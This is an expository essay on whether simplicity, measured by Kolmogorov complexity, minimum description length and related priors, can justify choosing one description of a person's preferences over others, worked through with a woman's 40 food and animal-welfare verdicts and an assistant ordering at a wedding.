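# Simplicity as a criterion for choosing among descriptions of human preferences

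## What is being described, and why several descriptions fit

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from their choices, statements or other evidence, so that an AI system can act on it. Any method for doing this produces a description of a person's preferences, but the evidence usually fits more than one description. A long list of particular preferences can fit a person's answers exactly as well as one general preference that implies them all. One proposed criterion for choosing among these descriptions is simplicity, which means taking the shortest one that fits. Statisticians and computer scientists have used this criterion for decades on other kinds of data. Preferences are harder to describe this way because people also have preferences about their own preferences, and because their behaviour reflects both what they value and the mistakes they make.

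### Inferring values from behaviour

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) divides the value learning problem into two stages, in which a system must first learn human values and then act in accordance with them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) notes that the alternative, writing formal representations of values by hand, is very hard, partly because it is difficult to put the precise meaning of a value in a given context into a form that a computer can use.

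Inverse reinforcement learning is one formal approach to the first stage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system searches for behaviour that collects the highest expected total over time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. The researcher supplies a record of what somebody did and describes the setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The algorithm treats the recorded behaviour as optimal, or nearly so, for some unknown reward function R, and searches for a function R̂ under which the best course of action matches the recorded one.

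People do not always pick the option they prefer, so many models of choice include some noise. The most common is called Boltzmann rationality (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation. The same model applies when a person states which of two options is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect such comparisons between a language model's answers and fit a reward function to them.

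Behaviour does not single out one reward function, however. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One extreme example assigns zero to everything, so no action is better than any other and whatever the person did was optimal. The noisy model has another ambiguity, because the chance of picking the better of two options depends only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. A difference of 2 with β = 1 gives about 88 per cent, and so does a difference of 1 with β = 2. We therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether a person has a strong preference and chooses carelessly, or has a weaker preference and chooses more carefully.

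Some differences between reward functions that fit the same behaviour are harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by ten never changes which action is best. Other differences stay hidden only until circumstances change. Suppose a cyclist always takes the river path to work rather than the main road. A reward for scenery and a penalty for riding among cars would each reproduce every trip. If the city then closes the main road to cars, the two reward functions may recommend different routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found a related problem in a simulated route-choice test based on Shanghai's road network, where correlations between the values made a traveller's value system harder to learn.

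Researchers therefore add a rule to break the tie. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from inferior alternatives, and later methods use entropy or statistical likelihood, among other criteria. Description length could also break the tie. It would also bear on how many general values to posit, which is often decided before learning starts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value its own reward function and represent a person's value system as a set of weights, so that the total reward is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …. Their algorithms learn the functions and the weights, but the researchers supply the list of value labels. Someone without such a list has to decide whether a dozen verdicts express one preference or several.

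### Two things called "higher-order preference"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. A first-order preference is about the world or one's own actions, such as not wanting to eat veal. Writers also use the term "higher-order preferences" for two largely unrelated things.

A general preference covers many first-order preferences, roughly as a rule covers its cases. For example, not wanting animals to suffer covers not wanting to eat veal, wear fur or buy eggs from caged hens. It is still a preference about the world, only with a wider scope.

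The other is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard example in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College outline his argument. An addict wants to take a drug but also wants to refrain, so his first-order desires conflict. He also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and distinguished it from merely wanting to have a desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting it ever to lead him to take the drug. The unwilling addict sides with one of his desires, so when the craving wins, he can say that it moved him against his will.

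Frankfurt contrasted him with a second addict, whom he called a wanton. The wanton has the same craving and may have the same conflict, but he never considers which desire he wants to win. The two addicts may behave identically. Sotala uses the unwilling addict to argue that a utility function, the economist's numerical summary of preferences, represents internal conflict poorly. The problem is worst if preferences are defined by choices, without reference to mental states, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. By that definition, the unwilling addict simply prefers the drug. Economists have largely declined to go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a learner that sees only choices is in much the same position, whatever its designers believe about the mind.

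A person can have a general preference without a meta-preference. Someone may recoil from animal suffering wherever she meets it and never have considered whether she wants to be that kind of person. The unwilling addict has a meta-preference that need not involve a general preference, since he rejects a single craving for a single drug. A person can also have a meta-preference about a general preference. A veterinary student's general aversion to animal pain may explain much of what she does, but she might wish it were weaker because it makes her hands shake when she operates.

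In work on AI, the second sense has become somewhat wider than Frankfurt's. In *A theory of human values*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses "meta-preferences" to cover both preferences over preferences and preferences over the method for combining them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do to a person, such as how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs. Neither use concerns generality, so finding the rule behind many of a person's verdicts does not establish whether she endorses it.

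### Forty verdicts and three descriptions

Suppose a person has given 40 verdicts on food, clothing and the treatment of animals. She will not eat veal or eggs from caged hens, she will not buy fur, and she objects to testing cosmetics on rabbits. She does not object to lentils, linen or keeping a dog in a warm house. Thirty-seven of the verdicts fit someone who wants to avoid what makes animals suffer. The other three concern family meals. She eats the goose at her parents' Christmas dinner, the lamb her grandmother cooks at Easter and the chicken at her brother's birthday, though she knows that none of these animals lived well.

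A candidate description is a complete account of her preferences that is compatible with this evidence. The three candidates compared here each reproduce all 40 verdicts, so we cannot use the recorded cases to choose among them. The last column of the table covers a case outside the record. Her brother is getting married, the main course is veal, and an AI assistant has to fill in the caterer's form for her.

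| Candidate | Content | Veal at the wedding |
|---|---|---|
| A list | 40 separate verdicts | No entry |
| One general preference with exceptions | Avoid what makes animals suffer, except at the three recorded family meals | Decline |
| Two general preferences | Avoid what makes animals suffer; eat what the family serves when it eats together, and let this come first where the two conflict | Accept |

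An assistant using the second candidate orders the vegetarian dish, because a wedding is not among the three exceptions. An assistant using the third orders the veal. One of these orders is a mistake, perhaps a small one, but the record does not show which.

The list leaves the assistant without an instruction. It could ask her, and for a wedding dinner it probably should, but a system that had to ask about every unrecorded case would have learned very little. It could instead follow her choice in the most similar recorded case. But veal at a wedding resembles both the veal she turned down in a restaurant and the lamb she ate with her family, and any rule for deciding which resemblance matters would itself be a general preference.

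Sotala gives a historical case with the same structure. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Once there were aircraft, the old rule, read literally, would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that the narrower idea of ownership took little away from landowners and made air travel possible. Judging this requires some understanding of why people wanted control of the air above their land, and a bare record of the preference "ownership extends upwards without limit" doesn't include those reasons. Sotala presents his reading of the court's motives as an intuition, but the point about the record does not depend on it.

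It can also be unclear how widely a general preference applies. The three family verdicts all concern meals, so they fit both a preference for eating what the family serves and a preference for following family customs of any kind. If her grandmother offers her an old fur coat after the wedding, she would decline it under the narrow preference but accept it under the wide one. Many other patterns also fit the evidence. Any ten further yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and each set, combined with the 40 recorded verdicts, makes a pattern that fits perfectly. Most of these patterns would look absurd to anyone who knew her, but the 40 verdicts can't be the reason, since they are the same in every pattern. Asking her more questions would rule out many patterns, but the answers to the remaining questions would be just as open, and an AI system in use will meet cases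 that nobody thought to ask about.

The record also lacks her meta-preferences, since all 40 verdicts are first-order. She may be glad that she puts her family before her principles on three days a year, or she may see those meals as lapses and wish she had the nerve to refuse the goose. If she sees them as lapses, she is a little like an unwilling addict, and an assistant that ordered the veal would predict her behaviour correctly but act against the preference she wants to prevail.

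### What would entitle a method to choose

Whether one of the candidates is right about the wedding depends on how the woman's preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways this can happen. She may already have a settled preference that a few minutes' thought would bring to light. Nothing about her may yet determine the answer, so that she could settle it either way. Or loyalty to family and concern for animals may resist comparison, in which case there is no ranking to discover. A candidate can be simply correct about the wedding only in the first case. In the other cases, a method that picks one adds something to her preferences, and it needs a justification for the addition as well as for the inference.

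Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different reason to care about general descriptions. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that current practice is wrong to treat preferences as an adequate representation of what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes that practice as the dominant technical paradigm. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, the list of 40 verdicts is accurate but leaves out the fact that the woman refused the veal and the fur for the same reason. This supports the general preference because it is her reason, whether or not it is short. A short rule can summarise her verdicts and still misstate why she gave them. She might avoid animal products because most of her friends do, and a rule about suffering would fit her verdicts nearly as well by accident.

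We might want a description of someone's preferences to predict her next verdict, to state her actual reasons, or to give an account she would accept on reflection. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in as well as on the description itself, and on its face, being short is different from meeting any of these aims. The question is what justifies a method in preferring one description over others that fit the same evidence, and whether being shorter is ever enough.

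## How the length of a description is measured

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of an object by the length of a computer program that produces it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that prints x and then stops. Compare two strings of 24 binary digits:

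- 000100010001000100010001
- 011101001101001001101011

Suppose one string of 24 digits repeats 0001 six times, and another looks like a record of coin tosses. The obvious way to describe the second is to read it out. At this length, the pattern in the first saves little or nothing, because the instruction to repeat takes up as much room as the string. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* makes the comparison with strings of 10,000 digits. A program that prints 2,500 copies of 0001 has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly be a print command followed by the whole string.

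Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much in any language. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and far fewer short programs, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the strings can have a program more than k bits shorter than themselves. For example, the chance of compressing a run of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Finding a much shorter description is therefore good evidence of a pattern, as long as we chose the language before seeing the data. Otherwise, we could design a language in which the digit 1 stands for the whole string.

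### How much the choice of language matters

K depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that |K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x. The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is a program that reads B programs and runs them. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that prints x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The interpreters do not depend on x, so neither does c.

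An interpreter of 100,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion digits. But a description of someone's preferences might be only a few hundred bits long, and then the constant can determine which description is shorter. For example, the two possible reasons for the woman's 40 verdicts are animal suffering and the example of her friends. Suppose language A has a word for suffering but none for following one's friends, which must be defined at length, and language B has the opposite vocabulary. With invented figures, the rule about suffering takes 80 bits in A and 300 in B, and the rule about friends takes 280 bits in A and 90 in B. The rule about suffering is then 200 bits shorter in A, but the rule about friends is 210 bits shorter in B. This is consistent with the theorem whenever c is at least 220. Changing the language can shift the gap between two descriptions by up to 2c.

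More evidence helps to choose between two rules if they fit it differently. Each verdict that only one rule predicts correctly adds to the other's total description length, and enough such verdicts will outweigh any constant difference due to the choice of language. But if both rules fit every verdict equally well, more verdicts won't change that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, because someone could devise a language that encodes a favoured account of a person as the digit 0. Such a language seems rigged, but how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses "simplicity realism" to mean the view that simplicity is objective and that the different measures all track it imperfectly.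 The measures often seem to him to agree, but he does not assume that this view is right.

One way to choose a language is to base it on what the learner already knows. A large language model has concepts of suffering and of friendship, so a description written for it only needs to point to one of them. Carlsmith considers a similar case, asking how many bits it takes to specify a goal for an AI system that already has a detailed model of the world. If that model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient labelling needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average, however intricate the concepts are. Measured this way, most of the 200-bit gap in the example could disappear. The labels might still differ in length, for instance if concepts that take fewer bits to store also take fewer bits to look up, and a model trained on other material might label the same concepts differently.

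### Why nobody can compute K

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Running every program in order of length until one prints x fails because some programs run forever, and no general test identifies them in advance. A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K(x) for any x. We could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

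A file compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), because the compressed file together with the decompressor is a program that outputs x. We generally cannot prove that no shorter program exists. A value learner that acts on the shortest description it has found so far might therefore reverse its answer after a longer search, even though the person has said nothing new.

### Two-part codes and the simplicity prior

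In 1978 the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length, a method that applies the same idea in languages simple enough to search. Its oldest form is the two-part code. The first part states a hypothesis H, and the second states the data D with the help of H. The method selects the hypothesis with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state what the hypothesis leaves open. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to n points. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors to list. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point and leaves no errors, but its coefficients are expensive. The total is usually smallest somewhere in between.

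If H assigns probabilities to the data, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. If H is a rule with exceptions, the second part can instead identify the exceptions. Picking d cases out of m takes log₂ C(m, d) bits, where C(m, d) is the number of ways to choose them, and *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* adds this quantity to the complexity of the model. For example, in a string of 10,000 binary digits with exactly 2,000 ones, stating the number of ones takes 14 bits and stating their positions takes about 7,213. This is more than 2,700 bits shorter than writing out the string, even though the pattern is only statistical.

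The link to probability comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log₂ P(H|D) = −log₂ P(D|H) − log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so we can ignore it when comparing them. The first term on the right is L(D|H). If we set the prior probability P(H) to 2^(−L(H)), the second term is L(H), so the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable. This is the simplicity prior, under which each additional bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. A hypothesis 10 bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. These numbers can serve as probabilities because, in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−L(H)) never add to more than 1.

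The derivation does not show that shorter hypotheses are more often true. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that the method in a sense replaces an unknown prior, which depends on the phenomenon, with a fixed one that depends on the code. Conversely, any prior can be converted into code lengths of −log₂ P(H), so someone could call whatever she already found likely "simple". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity and distinguishes it from Occam's razor, roughly the claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure are more likely to be true.

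Grünwald defends minimum description length without relying on that claim. He treats it as a strategy for small samples, in which a complicated hypothesis can fit accidents of the data and then predict badly. As more data arrive, the method can select more complicated hypotheses, so it can work even when the truth is very complicated. This argument is a good reason to use the method to predict a person's next verdict, but it has less to do with whether a description gives her actual reasons or whether she would accept it.

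Even for prediction, the best single hypothesis may not be enough. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with 1/3 being twice as likely. The more likely hypothesis gives a 1/3 chance of heads, but the best prediction is the weighted average of the two, 4/9. Similarly, an assistant that gives one description of a person's preferences a probability of 2/3 should not act as if the other had been ruled out, especially when a mistake would be serious.

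### Stand-ins for K

The Bayesian information criterion is one of the most common approximations. In bits, it scores a model with k adjustable parameters and n observations as

−log₂ P(D|H) + (k/2) · log₂ n,

where H is the best-fitting version of the model and the lowest score wins. The second term has a natural reading as description length. With n observations we can typically estimate a parameter to within about 1/√n, and stating a number that precisely takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For 1,000 observations the charge is about 5 bits per parameter. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, arrive at a charge within a constant of ½ log n for the one-parameter model of a biased coin, by adding up how well the model can fit every possible sequence of tosses.

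Counting parameters can be misleading. Grünwald describes a test of two formulas from psychophysics that relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens' formula is y = a·xᵇ and Fechner's is y = a·ln(x + b), each with a noise term, so both have two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials, even though Fechner's had produced the data, because Stevens' can take on more shapes. Counting rules, another stand-in for description length, is even more misleading, since "never eat veal" and "do what a kind person would do" each count as one rule, although the second can fit far more patterns of behaviour.

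A sparsity penalty grows with the weight a model places on each of its many possible components, which pushes most of the weights to zero. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) uses one to learn a person's utility function. In its example, a buyer prefers red for a Ferrari but blue for a Porsche, and also wants black seats in a red car and white seats in a blue one. A score for make and body colour together, plus another for body colour and seat colour, can represent these preferences, but a sum of separate scores for the three attributes cannot. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups that might need their own score, so the algorithm gives each group a weight and adds λ times the sum of the weights to the fitting error. A larger λ leaves fewer groups in the model. This resembles penalising a description for its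 length, but the penalty is not measured in bits, and somebody has to choose λ.

Herin and colleagues also show that one utility function can be written in several ways. The expression (x₁ − x₂)² + 2x₁(x₂ + x₃) + x₄ appears to involve an interaction between the first two attributes, but it simplifies to x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₃ + x₄, which has no such interaction. A fair measure should give both forms the same length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops two-part codes for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it.

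### Which object to measure

A researcher also has to choose what to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and limits and turns R into behaviour, p(R). The researcher could measure the length of a description of R alone, the pair (p, R), or the behaviour.

A description of what someone wants can differ greatly in length from a description of what they do. The rules for winning at chess fit on a page, but a strong player's replies to every possible position would fill a library. Conversely, someone with intricate tastes who lives in a town with one restaurant may eat the same dinner every night. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) measures the complexity of the sequence of actions a plan produces, and looks for plans that earn a high reward while keeping this complexity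 low. This makes sense for choosing a plan that is easy to carry out, but as a measure of what someone values, it would wrongly suggest that the diner has very simple tastes.

The choice of what to measure also affects how a method treats the woman's three family meals. She may value only the avoidance of suffering and give in to pressure at the table, or she may also value eating with her family and act on both values without error. The first account has the shorter reward function, but its planner has to describe how she gives in. If the method measures only the reward function, moving the meals into the planner adds no length, so the method will tend to classify exceptions as mistakes. If it measures both, the longer planner offsets the shorter reward function, and the totals may be close. Measuring only the behaviour cannot separate the two accounts, since both reproduce it exactly. Armstrong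 and Mindermann measure the planner and reward function together and prove that even this does not single out a sensible reward function.

Another option is to measure the length of the procedure that finds the values. A short procedure can have a very long output. A program of fixed size, plus a few bits to state n, prints the first n digits of pi, so those digits have low complexity even though they look patternless. Most procedures for finding values also take input from the person. "Ask her about each case after she has had a week to think, and record the answer" is a short instruction, but the answers could be very long, and most of the information in them comes from her. The complexity of the output is at most that of the procedure plus that of the input, up to a constant. The instruction to ask her stays the same length however complicated her answers are, so a preference for short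 values and a preference for short procedures can favour different candidates.

### Charging for computing time

The instruction to wait a week before each answer is short but slow, and K ignores the delay. A variant due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin includes it:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂(running time of p).

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its score. For example, a program of 100 bits that runs for 2³⁰ steps scores 130, and a program of 120 bits that finishes in 2⁵ steps scores 125, so the longer program has the better score. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) introduced the corresponding prior, which gives each program a weight of 2^(−length) divided by its running time.

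Including running time in the score makes the measure computable. Once we have a program with a score of 130, we can ignore every program longer than 130 bits and stop any other as soon as its score passes 130. The search therefore ends, although it can still take far too long. Filan and colleagues showed that their prior is computable in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm. They also showed that the prior predicts well when a reasonably fast process generates the data. If some program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

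In descriptions of preferences, counting running time toward length favours stored verdicts over long deliberation. The effect is mild under Kt, since a procedure that takes a billion times as long as looking up an answer adds about 30 bits, which a somewhat shorter text can offset. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a harsher version that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm, so a billion steps add a billion bits. Neither version removes the problem they prove for the pair.

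In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber argues for priors that penalize computation time, on the grounds that a programmer with limited resources would be unlikely to compute universes that take a long time. This reasoning doesn't seem to apply to a person's values. A woman may need months to decide whether she approves of eating a goose at Christmas, and her answer could be just as much her own as a quick one.

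## One general preference or many separate ones

The woman's 40 verdicts are few enough to work through by hand. We can count the bits using a communication problem from Quinlan and Rivest's *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (1989). A sender and a receiver have the same table of cases, but the receiver's copy lacks the last column, which gives the verdict in each case. The sender has to convey that column exactly, in as few bits as possible. She can send it entry by entry or use a two-part code, which gives a rule and then its exceptions. In our example, both already have the 40 questions about food, clothing and animals, so the sender only has to convey the answers.

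### Counting the bits

The list costs 40 bits, one for each yes or no. Suppose that the general preference, avoiding what makes animals suffer, costs 20 bits. This number is illustrative, as are the other rule lengths below. (A language with 1,024 equally likely terms needs 10 bits for each, so 20 bits would pay for two terms.)

The general preference gives the wrong answer for the goose, the lamb and the chicken, and the sender has to correct these. She first states how many exceptions there are. The number could be anything from 0 to 40, so this takes log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits. She then states which cases they are. There are C(40, 3) = 9,880 ways to pick three cases out of 40, so this takes another 13.3 bits. The total is

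20 + log₂ 41 + log₂ C(40, 3) ≈ 38.6 bits,

which is 1.4 bits shorter than the list.

A second general preference, for eating what the family serves, would account for all three exceptions. If describing it takes 12 bits, including the instruction that it comes first in a conflict, the total is 20 + 12 + log₂ 41 ≈ 37.4 bits. The last 5.4 bits are still needed to tell the receiver that no exceptions are left. Two general preferences therefore give the shortest of the three descriptions.

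The margins are narrow, and fairly small changes to the set-up reverse the order. All lengths in the table are in bits.

| Set-up | List | One general preference with exceptions | Two general preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 verdicts, three exceptions, all family meals | 40 | 38.6 | 37.4 |
| The same, with a fourth exception unrelated to family | 40 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Three exceptions, but the first preference costs 25 bits | 40 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
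| 80 verdicts, six exceptions, all family meals | 80 | 54.5 | 38.3 |

In the second row, the woman says that she would wear leather boots, and this change to one of the 40 verdicts is enough to make the list the shortest description. If the fourth exception had been another family meal, the description with two general preferences would have stayed at 37.4 bits. In the third row, the woman is the same as in the first row, but the language lacks a short term for animal suffering, and the list is again the shortest description. With 80 verdicts and the same proportion of exceptions, the description with one general preference is 25.5 bits shorter than the list, so five extra bits for vocabulary would no longer make the list shorter.

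Quinlan and Rivest found a similar result in a toy example, a table describing the weather on 14 Saturday mornings and whether each was suitable for some unspecified activity. A decision tree that tests the outlook and then humidity or wind classifies all 14 correctly. But encoding the tree takes 18.2 bits, and stating that it has no exceptions takes another 5.6, while listing the answers directly takes only 14. They concluded that this was too little data to justify any tree, and that the best guess for a new morning was the most common answer, whatever the weather. Similarly, someone who has given only 14 verdicts may well have a general preference that this method cannot detect.

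### When grouping pays

Take a rule that costs G bits and a record of n verdicts, k of which are exceptions to the rule. Grouping the verdicts under the rule gives a shorter description than listing them when

G + log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) < n.

For a 20-bit rule, this requires at least 25 verdicts with no exceptions, 30 with one, 35 with two, 39 with three and 43 with four. These totals include the exceptions, so each additional exception requires three or four more verdicts that follow the rule.

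For long records, log₂ C(n, k) is close to n·H(k/n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The condition then becomes approximately

G + log₂(n + 1) < n·(1 − H(k/n)).

The expression 1 − H(k/n) is the saving per verdict. If 7.5 per cent of the verdicts are exceptions, as in the woman's record, the saving is about 0.62 bits per verdict. It falls to 0.19 bits if a quarter are exceptions and to nothing if half are. (For a record as short as hers the exact formula is better, since the approximation charges 15.4 bits instead of 13.3 for locating the three meals.)

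The right-hand side grows in proportion to the number of verdicts, while on the left G is fixed and the logarithm grows slowly. Any rule that does noticeably better than chance will therefore eventually give a shorter description than the list. For example, a 20-bit rule that is right only 60 per cent of the time does so after about 850 verdicts, 340 of them exceptions. Such a description captures some regularity, but hardly anyone would call it an account of what the person values. With a lot of evidence, the comparison that matters is between different sets of rules.

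The same arithmetic applies to adding a second rule. If the second rule accounts for all k exceptions, it shortens the total description when it takes fewer than log₂ C(n, k) bits to state. With 40 verdicts, that limit is 5.3 bits for one exception, 9.6 for two and 13.3 for three. The 12-bit preference for eating with the family is worth adding after three family meals but not after two. It seems odd that one birthday chicken should make the difference between no family preference and one that overrides everything else. Statistical models that learn how strongly to group avoid this jump.

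### From bits to odds

A difference of 1.3 bits is weak evidence. The simplicity prior doubles the odds for each bit of difference, so it favours two general preferences over one with exceptions by about 2.4 to 1, and over the list by about 6.2 to 1. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are about 63 per cent for two general preferences, 26 per cent for one with exceptions, and 10 per cent for the list.

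An assistant that keeps only the shortest description ignores more than a third of the probability. To see how this affects the wedding, we need each candidate's forecast for case 41, the veal. Quinlan and Rivest point out that their code has the same length as one that predicts the verdicts one at a time by Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, after t cases with s exceptions, the probability that the next case is an exception is (s + 1)/(t + 2).

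With two general preferences, there have been no exceptions in 40 cases. She would therefore accept the veal with probability 41/42, or about 98 per cent. With one general preference, accepting the veal would be a fourth exception, with probability 4/42, or about 10 per cent. The list spends one bit on every answer, which amounts to treating yes and no as equally likely. Weighting the three forecasts gives

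0.635 × 0.976 + 0.263 × 0.095 + 0.102 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70.

So an assistant that used only the shortest description would be 98 per cent confident about the veal, when the calculation supports only 70 per cent. It might reasonably fill in the caterer's form at 98 per cent, but should probably ask her first at 70 per cent.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, prove a general bound on the prediction error of a learner that relies on one description at a time. They assume that the true description is among the candidates and has starting probability w. If the learner weights all the candidates, its total prediction error over an unlimited series of cases is at most ln(1/w). If it uses only the best candidate at each step, their bound is 21/w. For a true description of 32 bits, where w is 2⁻³², the first bound is about 22 and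 the second about 90 billion. Both are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts of typical performance, and both learners converge on the truth. But a person affected by the assistant's mistakes before then has a reason to prefer the learner that weights all the candidates.

The percentages also depend on which candidates we include. The second preference could cover family customs of any kind, including wearing her grandmother's old fur coat, instead of only family meals. If this wider version also takes 12 bits to describe, each version gets about 39 per cent, one general preference falls to 16 per cent and the list to 6. Under both versions she would probably accept the veal, so the weighted forecast for the wedding rises from 70 to 80 per cent, even though she has said nothing new.

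### Exceptions as errors or as values

In the description with one general preference, the sender uses 18.6 bits to identify the goose, the lamb and the chicken, whether these meals were lapses or occasions when the woman did what she most wanted. Labelling a meal as either one would add one bit. The two readings are therefore equally long, but they lead to opposite instructions. Suppose the assistant orders the food for next Christmas. It should help her avoid another lapse if the goose was one, but order the goose if she values eating it with her parents.

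One response is to decide in advance how much error to expect in her verdicts. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) compares moral reasoning to fitting a curve to data points. The data points are intuitions about particular cases, the curve is a set of principles, and the fit has to allow for errors in the intuitions. He argues that the larger the errors we expect, the simpler the principles we should prefer, because larger errors make it harder to tell a real bend in the curve from noise.

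If we expect a proportion e of the woman's verdicts to be errors, each exception adds log₂((1 − e)/e) bits to the description. At an error rate of 10 per cent, an exception adds 3.2 bits, so the three family meals add 9.5. This is less than the 12 bits for the family preference, so the shortest description has one general preference and treats the meals as errors. At an error rate of 1 per cent, each exception adds 6.6 bits and the three add 19.9, so the shortest description includes the family preference. Whether eating with her family counts as something she values therefore depends on the error rate we assume, and her 40 verdicts aren't enough to determine what that rate should be.

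For prediction, we can at least test such assumptions on new cases. Quinlan and Rivest tried multiplying the description length of the data, including the exceptions, by a constant c. With c = 1, which gives the ordinary sum, their trees were probably too small on two of the six data sets. Setting c to 2 produced larger trees and cut the error rate on new cases from 17.9 to 11.5 per cent on one of these and from 20.5 to 13.5 per cent on the other. They had little theory to justify any value other than 1. A similar test could show which value of c gives the best predictions of what the woman will eat, but it could not distinguish a regular lapse from a regular choice, because both are equally predictable.

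Hanson looks for evidence of error outside the verdicts themselves. He suggests distrusting an intuition if it has a very accidental history or reflects a hidden bias towards oneself or one's own group, and he argues that common intuitions about health care have both features. Beckstead, in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, also considers moral intuitions less reliable than many would hope. He cites the absurd social practices that people accepted in the past, psychological research on biases, and deep inconsistencies among common moral convictions. The family meals do favour the woman's own group, but not in a hidden way, since she knows how the goose lived and eats it because her parents cooked it.

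These arguments are also hard to apply to value learning, because Hanson wants to know which moral principles are true, while an assistant filling in the caterer's form has to know what the woman values. A sincere judgement can be wrong by Hanson's standard even if the person would never give it up, but for the assistant, an error is a judgement that departs from the woman's own values. Evidence that people are bad at finding moral truth gives the assistant little reason to think that she doesn't want to eat with her family.

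Treating too few exceptions as errors also causes problems. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that moral philosophers should worry, as scientists do, about fitting their models too closely to the data. Philosophers tend to treat any counterexample as a reason to revise or replace the principle. If they keep adding clauses to match each intuitive verdict, they may produce a principle that fits every known case but predicts new ones badly. "Avoid what makes animals suffer, except on religious holidays and brothers' birthdays" fits all 40 of the woman's verdicts in this way.

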